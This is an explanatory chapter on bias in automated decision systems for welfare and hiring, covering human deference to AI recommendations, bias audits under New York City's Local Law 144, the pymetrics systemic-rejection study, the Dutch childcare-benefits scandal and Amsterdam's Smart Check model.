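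An assessment also needs a reader who can refuse approval. Canada requires ministers' approval only for Level IV systems, and EU regulators will receive assessments but won't have to approve them. In most cases, therefore, the organisation that wants the system decides whether its own assessment is good enough. Requiring outside approval for every chatbot on a government website would be slow and expensive, but it is easier to justify for software that can stop a disabled person's income.

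## Putting the system into use

A system can pass its tests and its impact assessment and still lead to unjust outcomes once staff begin to use it. The people it is used on may differ from those in the test data. An organisation may use it for a new purpose, which Suresh and Guttag call deployment bias. Staff may also follow its recommendations for some people and override them for others.

Suppose a benefits office buys software that flags 80% of incorrect claims and 5% of correct ones. The vendor tested it in a city where 10% of claims were incorrect. Out of 1,000 claims, it flagged 80 incorrect ones and 45 correct ones, so 64% of the flags were right. In a town where only 2% of claims are incorrect, the same software flags 16 incorrect claims and 49 correct ones out of 1,000, so only a quarter of the flags are right. That may be tolerable if a flag leads to a phone call. If the office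 later starts suspending payments on flagged claims, it is using the software for a new purpose that the original test does not justify.

Uneven use of a system is harder to spot because testing its scores alone would not reveal it. In 2011 Kentucky made release without cash bail the default for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. The economist Alex Albright found that, among defendants with moderate scores, judges overrode this default more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants.

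### Is a human reviewer a safeguard?

Organisations often respond to concerns about bias by saying that a person makes the final decision. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they do not reject applicants without human review.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether human review removes bias. The study asked 528 people in the United States to screen applicants for 16 jobs, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. Each shortlist had five men. Two were white, two shared another race (Black, Hispanic or Asian), and the fifth lacked the qualifications. The first four were equally qualified, and their names and club memberships signalled their race. Participants had four minutes to choose three men, so anyone who avoided the unqualified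 one had to choose two of one race and one of the other.

Participants did this four times, first without advice and then with simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The moderate bias matched what the researchers had measured in real language models, or reversed it. These are the results for high-status jobs:

| Recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
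|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants who showed almost no racial preference when deciding on their own reproduced a moderate bias in the system's recommendations nearly exactly, in either direction. They resisted severe bias a little. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor often shifted their decisions towards them.

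The university reports that bias dropped by 13% when participants first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. The paper supports only the weaker claim that the order of the tasks mattered overall, because none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. Participants' test scores also did not predict their choices, so any reminder about stereotypes might have worked as well.

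The experiment's design made it easy to defer to the AI. A recommendation is a reasonable way to choose between equally good candidates, and most participants were not professional recruiters. In 15% of the original trials, participants picked the unqualified man, whom the AI never recommended, and the researchers discarded those trials. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an attentive recruiter would accept the AI's recommendation of a clearly worse candidate. But real shortlists often contain several people of similar merit, and a biased recommendation does harm when recruiters use it to choose between them.

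*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment with 1,411 professionals in human resources or banking in Germany and Italy. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. Some had no advice, some had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and some had advice from a "generic" model that used both and strongly favoured men. Participants followed the two models equally often, even though the researchers warned those using the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

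The fair model reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, and some participants overrode it to suit their own preferences. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the model.

A human reviewer can catch a garbled record or hear an explanation that the software has no field for, and someone has to be accountable for the decision. But a person looking at a few résumés can't see a pattern that appears only across hundreds of them. An organisation should not rely on human review to protect against group bias unless it has tested its own reviewers.

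### Where AI has narrowed gaps

People's readiness to follow AI can also help when the AI is less biased than the people it advises. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024) advertised a real web developer job and invited 726 applicants to a written online interview. They told a randomly chosen group that AI would evaluate their answers, and told the rest that a hiring team would. With AI evaluation, the share of women who completed the interview rose from 52% to 69%, while the share of men fell from 60% to 48%. In a separate survey, women in the technology sector expected more bias from human evaluators than from AI.

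The researchers then asked 507 people who worked in technology to score applicants out of 100. When evaluators saw first names, men averaged 74.5 and women 71.6. The gap disappeared when the researchers hid the names, which suggests that evaluators were reacting to gender. The gap shrank to about one point when evaluators saw names together with a score from a commercial AI tool. This change in the average gap could have been due to chance, but the change among the highest-scoring applicants, who are most likely to be hired, was statistically significant.

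The AI tool scored men and women about equally, so evaluators who moved closer to its scores treated them more equally. Avery and colleagues estimated that a tool would need a bias of about 25% against women before it put fewer of them among the top candidates than human evaluation did. The estimate assumes that women would stay just as keen to apply and that evaluators would give a biased score as much weight as an unbiased one.

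A later experiment, reported in *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026), supports only part of this. Among 3,296 applicants for technology jobs, the gender gap in completion this time did not depend on whether AI or people would evaluate them. The effect on women's applications may therefore depend on the type of interview, or may have faded as AI became familiar.

The evidence on scoring is stronger. Professional recruiters and a widely used AI tool scored the same 1,019 interviews. Shortlisting by the AI's scores instead of the recruiters' raised the share of women by over ten percentage points and the share of applicants from under-represented racial minorities by over seven. The AI's scores were also at least twice as good at predicting who would have a new job or a senior post a year later. The tool was therefore probably not simply favouring weaker candidates,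 although success with other employers is not the same as doing the job well.

AI may also help by conducting job interviews while people make the hiring decisions. In *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026), either a human recruiter or an AI voice agent interviewed 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs, and human recruiters then decided whom to hire. Applicants interviewed by AI were 12% more likely to get an offer. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* adds that these applicants reported half as much gender discrimination.

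### Comparing a system with the people it replaces

A claim that an AI system is better than people is about a particular system and group of staff. To test it, an organisation should have the system and the staff assess the same cases separately, and judge both by an outcome that neither controls. It should also test staff who can see the system's advice, because it usually plans to use the two together, and the combination may perform differently from either alone.

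Outcomes are missing for people the old process rejected, as they are in a lender's records. One remedy is to accept a few borderline applicants at random, which gives a fair sample of people whom staff or software would have turned away.

The comparison also has to begin before anyone gets a score, because a new process changes who reaches that stage. For each group,

overall selection rate = share who finish the application × share of finishers selected.

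Suppose 100 women and 100 men start an application that includes a recorded interview, and 35 women and 45 men finish it. If the software selects 20% of each group, seven women and nine men advance. A test of the software alone gives an impact ratio of 1, but the ratio for the whole process is 0.78, which is below the four-fifths threshold.

Drop-out on this scale is realistic. In the 2026 experiment by Avery and colleagues, 85% of applicants continued when they only had to confirm their interest, 68% when they had a live online interview, and 40% when they had to record answers alone. Women were about five percentage points less likely than men to complete the recorded interview, and many of the best-qualified applicants dropped out too. *Better Together* (2025) found that about 25% of applicants invited to a 30–40 minute AI interview completed it.

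Hiring software and human recruiters can be equally biased on average and still have different consequences for applicants. Someone rejected by one prejudiced recruiter may do better with the next, but if many employers use the same software, it may reject that person at all of them.

### People who cannot use the system

People who do not use the internet cannot use online AI systems. In 2025 they numbered about 2.2 billion, roughly a quarter of the world's population, according to the International Telecommunication Union. People who are online may still lack the skills these systems require. In *Towards Designing for Resilience*, Romero Lauro, Gautam and Kotturi (2026) point out that tools such as ChatGPT are designed for people who can manage passwords, convert files, and copy and paste. Their own business-planning tool, which 30 entrepreneurs in Pittsburgh used, accepted speech instead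 of typing and came with workshops where people could help one another.

Disabled people often meet barriers that a designer could have removed. WebAIM, an accessibility organisation, checked the home pages of a million leading websites in 2025 and found detectable accessibility faults on 94.8% of them. Automated interviews add new obstacles. In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union filed a complaint for a deaf Indigenous woman who had sought a promotion at the software company Intuit. She said Intuit refused her request for human captioning in a video interview on HireVue's platform, then denied her the promotion and advised her to practise "active listening". Both companies denied wrongdoing, and HireVue said Intuit had not used its AI assessment.

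Software can exclude people who don't speak the languages it offers, even when it works as intended. From 2023 until January 2025, most people seeking asylum at an official crossing on the US–Mexico border had to book an appointment through CBP One, a government phone app. It offered only English, Spanish and Haitian Creole, so speakers of other languages had to find someone to help them. Aid workers also reported that the app's face check often failed for people with dark skin, though nobody published failure rates by race.

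In 2006 Indiana hired a group of companies led by IBM to modernise applications for food assistance, cash welfare and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The service became harder to reach, because applicants who had dealt with a local caseworker now had to use a website, a call centre and a central office for documents. If they missed a call or the office lost a form, the state could refuse them for "failure to cooperate".

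Indiana introduced the new process in some counties before others, which allowed the economists Derek Wu and Bruce Meyer to estimate its effect. After a year, enrolment had fallen by 15% in food assistance, 24% in cash welfare and 4% in Medicaid. The state cancelled the contract in 2009. The software was ordinary automation, not AI, but a chatbot that replaces a benefits office's front desk could have the same effect. The chatbot's accuracy figures would not show the fall in enrolment, because they cover only people who got through.

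### From pilot to switching off

An organisation can start by running the system on live cases without showing staff its recommendations, then comparing these with the decisions staff make as usual. It can then show the recommendations to staff in a random half of cases at one office. The team should write down the end date and the test for success in advance, because otherwise the pilot will tend to become permanent. It should also be ready to drop the system afterwards, as Amsterdam did.

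People need notice before the decision, in a language they can read. The notice should explain what the software does and how to ask for a phone call, a paper form or a human interview without being penalised. After a refusal, they need reasons they can check for mistakes, such as "We counted €2,400 of income in March, and the limit is €2,100", rather than "Your risk score was 0.71".

An appeal route works only if people can afford to use it. It should be free and available by phone or in person. The organisation should have a deadline to answer, and any existing benefit should continue until it does. The reviewer needs the power to change the decision. Because people follow AI recommendations closely, the reviewer should form a view before seeing what the software advised.

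Appeals reveal only some mistakes. Suppose an office refuses 1,000 claims, 100 people appeal and 50 win. If a random check of the other 900 refusals finds that 15% were wrong, there are about 135 more mistakes that nobody challenged. These mistakes may mostly affect people who fear the authorities or don't read the language well, so the office should check a random sample of decisions every month and report the errors by group.

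Overall figures are not enough because they can hide disparities. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes an audit of about 497,000 records in which a public employment service matched candidates with vacancies. The audit found overall parity between groups, but disparities by salary, age and combinations of traits. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends showing decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. A manager can also plant a few wrong recommendations, under controlled conditions, to see whether reviewers notice.

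The office should decide before launch what would make it stop. The figures below are only examples.

| What the office monitors | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals found in random checks | Above 5% for any group, two months running | Officers decide all of that group's cases without the software |
| Planted errors | Reviewers miss more than one in five | The office suspends the software until review works |
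| Unfinished applications | Ten points higher than before launch for any group | The office reopens the old way to apply |
| Waiting time for appeals | More than four weeks on average | The software recommends no more refusals until the backlog clears |

A named person must have the authority to act on these triggers. The office also needs enough trained staff to do the work by hand, or it will be unable to switch the software off, whatever the figures show.

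### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare benefit. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and sent those with the highest scores to an official for checking. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the official got no information about why a score was high. The Dutch data protection authority found that the model discriminated by using whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen as a risk indicator.

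The model was only one of the causes. Officials also investigated whole groups of parents because they used the same childminding agency. Once an investigation began, the authority applied the law on an all-or-nothing basis. A parent who had received €12,000 could have to repay all of it if they could not prove they had paid a few hundred euros of their own share. Many families fell deep into debt. The authority refused standard repayment plans to parents it judged, often on little evidence, to have acted deliberately or with gross negligence.

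Parents could appeal, but the appeals did not protect them. The authority often did not tell them which document was missing or what they had done wrong. It took far too long to answer objections and withheld relevant papers from some case files. The country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, so parents who reached a judge could still lose. Counting successful appeals would therefore have made the system seem to work better than it did.

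In 2017 the National Ombudsman also criticised the authority's treatment of more than 200 families whose benefits it had stopped in a single investigation, and recommended compensation. A monthly check of investigations by nationality and income could have shown which groups were investigated most, and a review of randomly selected repayment demands could have shown how small many of the alleged faults were. Either would have required the authority to accept that its decisions might be wrong, at a time when it was under political pressure to be strict after an earlier fraud case.

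In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the affair an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the following month. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. Human officials had taken part at every stage, from checking flagged applications to ruling on appeals.

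## Auditing a system in use

A bias audit tests a system's real or simulated decisions for differences between groups. The result can depend on which decisions the auditor combines. For example, if a vendor's software screens applicants for two jobs, an audit that combines both jobs may give a different result from one that examines each job separately.

| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
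|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.60 for Black applicants |
| Job 2 | 50 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 0.71 for white applicants |
| Both jobs pooled | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

The ratio is perfect when the two jobs are pooled, but each job on its own fails the four-fifths rule, and neither gap is likely to be due to chance. A Black applicant rejected for job 1 gains nothing from the high rate at which the software recommends Black applicants for job 2.

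Pooling applicants across jobs can also produce a racial gap that doesn't exist within any single job. Suppose a system recommends 60% of applicants for one job and 20% for another, with the same rates for each race. If 80 of 100 white applicants and only 20 of 100 Black applicants apply for the first job, and the rest apply for the second, the pooled rates are 52% and 28%, a ratio of 0.54. An auditor therefore needs to know which job each person applied for.

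### Who can audit

Four kinds of auditor can examine a hiring system, and each sees only part of it.

| Auditor | What it can use | What can mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor | Scores and recommendations for all its clients' applicants | It may pool its clients' data, often doesn't know applicants' race, and has a product to sell. |
| A hired auditor | Whatever the vendor or employer hands over | The client can pick flattering data, restrict access or try another auditor. |
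| A regulator | Complaints, published documents and records it can demand | Few applicants know enough to complain, and its staff may lack technical skill. |
| Outside researchers and journalists | Published audits, test applications and data a company agrees to share | Test applications don't reveal whether software or a person rejected them, and companies that share data may be unusual. |

The hiring-software company pymetrics went through three of these checks. Its own researchers compared selection rates across all its clients and found no gap that would call for scrutiny. Outside researchers funded by pymetrics inspected seven of its models and confirmed that the models had been constrained during training to avoid adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues measured the gap job by job among the people who applied, which neither earlier check had done. They used data that pymetrics supplied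 under an agreement that gave it no power to edit or veto the research.

### What the pymetrics data showed

Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as planning ability, trust and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish how at least 50 current employees in the role played the games from how random people in its database did. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5. Employers got 2,404 applications per position on average, so a person was unlikely to read an application that pymetrics had not recommended.

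The data cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. They easily pass the four-fifths rule when pooled but fail it when analysed by position.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled recommendation rate (58.3% for white applicants) | 52.5% | 53.3% |
| Pooled impact ratio | 0.90 | 0.91 |
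| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 10.62% | 5.32% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.87% | 14.74% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.70% | 18.53% |
| Further applications the models would have recommended at the most selected group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

The percentages exclude positions where too few applicants had stated their race, so they cover 772 positions for Black applicants and 883 for Asian applicants. A position counted as having adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. The researchers also corrected for the number of tests, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5%. Without this correction, the figures would be 17.6% for Black applicants and 8.5% for Asian applicants. An agency investigating a single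 employer might reasonably use the uncorrected test. With the correction, only 0.5% of positions had adverse impact on white applicants.

The problem affected Black applicants in 16.7% of computing and mathematical positions but only 3.1% of sales positions. Even pooling positions by occupation would have hidden nearly all of it, since only architecture and engineering had an overall ratio below 0.8 for either group.

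The data the models received from the games did not include anyone's name or race. Pymetrics' attempts to remove bias may have failed because the applicants for a given job differed from the people it had tested the model on, though the study did not establish the cause.

### Rejected everywhere

The study also asked how often the same person failed at every position. The researchers call this systemic rejection and compare it with what would happen if each decision were independent. If an applicant tries *k* positions with recommendation rates *s*₁ to *s*ₖ, the independent baseline is

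P(rejected everywhere) = (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂) … (1 − *s*ₖ).

The baseline is the chance that *k* different people, picked at random and each applying to one of the positions, would all be rejected. The models rejected 41.8% of applicants on average, which gives a baseline of 0.418⁴, or about 3%, for four positions. However, 10% of people who applied to four positions were rejected from all of them, as were 4% of those who applied to ten. Using the average rate gives only a rough estimate, but the study's own baseline, which used each position's actual rate, was also significantly lower than the observed figure for every number of applications.

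Pymetrics reused a person's game results for 330 days, so a poor session counted against every application in that time. It also used 42 models for positions at more than one company, so a person who applied to a second company with the same model and game results would get the same result again.

For comparison, the researchers analysed the experiment that sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to large US companies. The independent baseline predicted very well how often applicants in that experiment were rejected by every employer. The researchers suggest that the excess at pymetrics may be specific to screening by one vendor. The experiment used résumés made to be about equally appealing, which weakens the comparison. Real applicants differ in ability, and a weak one may be rejected everywhere even if every employer judges independently.

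Applying more widely would have helped. The researchers had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 models, and every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But nobody applies for every job, so the researchers also limited each person to models that shared applicants with the models that had originally assessed that person. It then took 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected by every model below 0.1%, compared with ten if the models' decisions had been independent.

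Several limits apply to the whole study:

- The data end in 2022, and game-based tests may behave differently from software that reads résumés.
- About 60% of applicants have no recorded race. The researchers expect that they undercounted the affected people and positions, but the percentages could be too high or too low if people who state their race differ from those who don't.
- Nobody tested whether the scores predicted good work, so the study can't show how many of the rejected applicants would have done the job well.
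- The researchers did not see whom employers finally hired, or whether a fairer model would have served them equally well.

### Do shared algorithms wrong anyone?

Algorithmic monoculture is the use of one algorithm, or several similar ones, by many decision-makers. The philosopher Kathleen Creel, who co-wrote the pymetrics study, argues that it can wrong the people it shuts out, even if they do not all share a race or sex. She thinks they could reasonably reject the arrangement if a cheap, workable alternative would reduce exclusion rather than merely shift it to other people. She favours having each firm add some randomness to its screening.

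Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that sharing an algorithm does not change the number of jobs. Suppose three people apply to two firms, which each hire one person in turn. If all rankings are equally likely, candidate C has a one in three chance of getting no job, whether or not the firms share an algorithm. With a shared algorithm, there are six possible rankings, and C comes last and gets no job in two of them. With separate algorithms, there are 36 possible pairs of rankings, and C gets no job in 12. Even with a shared algorithm, C can still get a job if the first firm rejects them, because the second firm hires the runner-up.

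Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that passing a screening stage is worth much to someone who doesn't get the job. They show that whether a shared algorithm is worse for whole groups depends on the assumptions. If every available algorithm puts some group at the bottom, sharing one is more likely to leave a group with no jobs at all. If no algorithm is that biased, separate algorithms carry the greater risk, because an unlucky combination of rankings can still shut a group out. A shared algorithm may also make discrimination easier to find and remove. They give more weight to the objection that several algorithms together contain more information than one and are more likely to lead employers to try unfamiliar kinds of candidates, although a single system that combined them might do as well.

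Hedden and Raghavan's argument is convincing about the number of people left without work, but less so about how long the same people stay out of work. Pymetrics used a fixed cut-off, so a rejected applicant did not move up when a stronger one took a job elsewhere. A capable person whom a shared algorithm misjudges is rejected repeatedly because of the same mistake, and long unemployment especially harms people's finances, health and prospects. Hedden and Raghavan mention Kyle Behm, an applicant who kept being turned down and later learned that the firms all used the same algorithm, which seemed to have marked him down for a mental health condition. He had a strong complaint because his condition was a bad reason to reject him, whereas someone who could not do the work would have a much weaker one.

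An audit of one employer can't detect this kind of harm. Detecting it requires data on the same applicants across employers, which usually only the vendor has.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The city council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and enforcement began in July 2023. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, employers and employment agencies may not use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year and they have published information about the audit and notified candidates.

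An independent auditor must report selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law does not cover age or disability. It also sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer may publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, subject to ordinary discrimination law. The notice must tell candidates how to request another process, but the employer does not have to provide one unless another law requires it.

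The law's biggest weakness is its scope. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers using identical software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students looked for audits and notices from 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audits and 13 notices. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, a situation they call "null compliance". An employer whose audit was not found might have used no such tool, considered its tool outside the law, or hidden or withheld the audit. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not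 apply to them. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the students did not apply for jobs, so they would have missed any notice sent only to applicants.

Employers also have a reason to keep bad results private. A discrimination lawsuit based on a published audit could cost far more than the fines, which run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day and total at most $547,500 a year, according to the same research group. Several auditors told the group that clients had paid for an audit and then not published it. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, although auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that test.

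Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected a larger set of 116 audits published up to November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is less at odds with the earlier figure than it seems, because each audit contains many ratios. The audits themselves were often poor:

- In 83%, some applicants' race or sex was missing.
- In 62%, the researchers could not tell which jobs the audit covered.
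- Some auditors had no real applicants to study and produced scores with a random-number generator.
- The rules let employers that use the same tool pool their data, so an employer's published audit might contain few or none of its own decisions.

Given the pymetrics study, the last point matters most. Bommasani and colleagues note that the city's worked example appears to merge data from different jobs and employers. An auditor who followed this example might report no problems with the pymetrics models.

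### The Comptroller's audit and enforcement in 2026

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of New York City's first two years of enforcing its AI hiring law and called the enforcement ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city had found one problem when it reviewed 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

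The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline about hiring tools, 75% never reached the department. According to Cunningham and Witt's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), the department had also arranged for technical help from the city's technology office but did not consistently use it to decide whether the law covered a tool.

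The department agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints, staff training and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. It also has a more aggressive commissioner. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, has taken over with more money and staff and a new research and analytics division. It advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them. In the autumn Levine presented an AI strategy that stresses enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). But the department is also acting against personalised prices, hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel, so its larger budget won't all go to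 overseeing hiring tools.

More staff can find missing notices and badly made audits, but it would take an amendment to stop employers from avoiding the law by giving the software's score slightly less weight. Meanwhile, the council has ordered a study in *Local Law No. 25* (2026) of how these tools affect employees.

Connecticut has drawn on New York's law but left out the requirement to audit such tools for bias. From October 2027, employers there will only have to tell people about the tools. Courts may, however, consider evidence of testing when they hear a discrimination claim, which gives employers some reason to test. New York's law requires employers to publish results that could be used against them and offers no protection in return.

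### What a credible audit must contain

An audit should use the employer's real decisions and cut-off, and report each job separately. For tools that produce scores, Local Law 144 instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 52 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women score above the median, a ratio of 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 20 people, 14 men and 6 women, the ratio that matters to applicants is 6/14, or 0.43.

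It should also show how much the missing data could change the result. If *n* members of a group are known to have applied, the tool selected *s* of them, and *x* applicants did not state their race, the group's true selection rate lies between

*s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*).

Suppose the tool selected 45 of 100 Black applicants and 50% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. If another 50 applicants did not state their race, the Black selection rate could be from 30% to 63%, and the ratio from 0.60 to 1.27. These extremes assume that all 50 were Black and that the tool selected either all or none of them. Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios they could check in this way might have been below 0.8. The figure fell to 28% under the milder assumption that the missing applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the rest. An auditor can narrow the range by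 reporting the selection rate of the people who did not answer.

Gerchick and colleagues make ten recommendations for future laws, and the pymetrics study suggests some more. Together they imply that a credible audit should include:

- results for age and disability as well as race and sex, and for combinations of traits where numbers allow;
- evidence that the score predicts performance in the job;
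- tests the auditor designed and ran on the system, not only figures the client supplied;
- the tool's version, the jobs and dates covered, and the source of all data;
- results for the whole hiring process, including what people did with the software's recommendations;
- a conclusion reached under published criteria, and the name of whoever must act on it.

The regulator should keep every audit in a public register so that an employer can't quietly replace a bad one. When a job has few applicants, its results will be too uncertain on their own, so the auditor can combine similar jobs at the same employer, provided they disclose this in the report and include the separate figures.

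### Who should pay

Under Local Law 144, the company whose tool is being audited normally chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who reports bad results may therefore lose the client to a more lenient competitor. Wright and colleagues cite research on air pollution which found that both auditors and the firms they checked had reported false data.

Esther Duflo and colleagues also tested a remedy in that field, in the Indian state of Gujarat. They assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. Hiring software is harder to measure than factory pollution, but its auditors have much the same incentive.

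Companies that profit from a tool should therefore pay for its audit, but through a fee to a fund that the regulator uses to pay an auditor it appoints. The vendor should pay for the analysis across all its clients, because it holds the data, and each employer should pay for the check on its own cut-offs and decisions. Basing the fee on the number of applicants would keep the cost low for small employers. The fee would also give employers another reason to claim that their tools are exempt, so the law should require them to register every screening tool, including those they think are exempt.

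Independent researchers need a different arrangement, because a fee does not get them any data. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing records as pymetrics did. They want legislators to consider giving researchers a right of access, like the one the EU's Digital Services Act created for data held by the largest online platforms.

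## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model, step by step

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to choose which welfare applications its fraud investigators should examine. The city began work on it in 2019, hoping to treat applicants more fairly than its caseworkers did, and followed most of the usual advice. It chose a model that people could inspect, tested it for bias, corrected the bias it found, assessed the effect on human rights, and consulted experts and benefit recipients. The city then tried the model on real applications and abandoned it in November 2023 because it could not show that the model did not discriminate.

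The public knows a lot about the project because the city handed over its code and documents as soon as journalists asked. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) is a joint investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains the method. Privacy law stopped the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists designed tests, and the city ran them and returned only totals. The city could not reproduce all its earlier figures exactly, but the results were much the same.

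### The process the city wanted to improve

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker looks for irregularities and may pass the application to investigators. The investigators can demand bank records, summon the applicant and visit their home, sometimes unannounced. Meanwhile, payments may arrive late. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, and in those cases the city may have "wrongly harassed people", according to Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser and former fraud investigator.

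Before Smart Check, the city used cruder methods. It visited every applicant at home until 2007, and it once used a "Fraud Scorecard" that counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors. Smart Check was meant to eventually take over the caseworker's first review of an application. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of cases. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people from facing debt collection.

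A flag from the model would not by itself lead to a refusal. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national register of government algorithms (the Algorithm Register), describes three human steps after a flag. One employee checks whether the application merits investigation, a second investigates, and a third makes the decision.

### Fifteen inputs and a cut-off

The model used 15 pieces of information, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and also postcodes, which can act as a proxy for ethnicity.

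They chose an "explainable boosting machine", which in its basic form adds up a separate contribution from each input:

log-odds = *b* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*₁₅(*x*₁₅).

Each *x* is an input, each *f* is a curve that the model learned from past cases, and *b* is a constant. The model converted the total to a score between 0 and 1 and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. Staff could plot each curve to see, for instance, how much an applicant's assets had raised the score.

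They could not tell from the curves whether the training labels were right. The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations, in which staff had judged whether a case was "investigation-worthy", and the city admitted that this judgement was subjective. The records also covered only people the city had already chosen to investigate. Staff had given more than half of these cases the "investigation-worthy" label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the benefit population.

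### Sharing out the wrongful flags

Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among people who did not merit investigation (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

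Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants did worse on the last. The city chose to equalise the false positive share because a needless investigation harms the person investigated, and it wanted to spread that burden evenly. It rejected the false discovery rate, which it saw as mainly a measure of the model's efficiency.

Equalizing the false positive share would not have equalized the false positive rate. A group's false positive share is its false positive rate multiplied by the share of its members who did not merit investigation. The figures in the table imply that about 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch ones did not merit investigation. If the city had brought both groups to a false positive share of 15%, the false positive rate would still have been 28% for Dutch applicants and 37% for non-Dutch ones, so non-Dutch applicants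 who did not merit investigation would have remained more likely to be flagged. The gap would be much smaller among ordinary applicants, because most people in every group do not merit investigation.

### The first version and its correction

In May 2022 the city ran the model on applications from the previous year. Staff re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city also measured the bias of its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before they replace people with software. The table shows who was more likely to be wrongly flagged at each stage.

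| Stage | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch nationals | Women |
| First version of the model | Non-Dutch nationals, by 30%; people with a non-Western nationality, by nearly 100% | Men, by 14% |
| After correction | Almost no difference | Men |
| Live pilot | Dutch nationals | Women, by 22% |

The team corrected the model by reweighting its training data. Among past cases that had merited investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among cases that had not, it did the reverse. It did not try to correct the gap between men and women.

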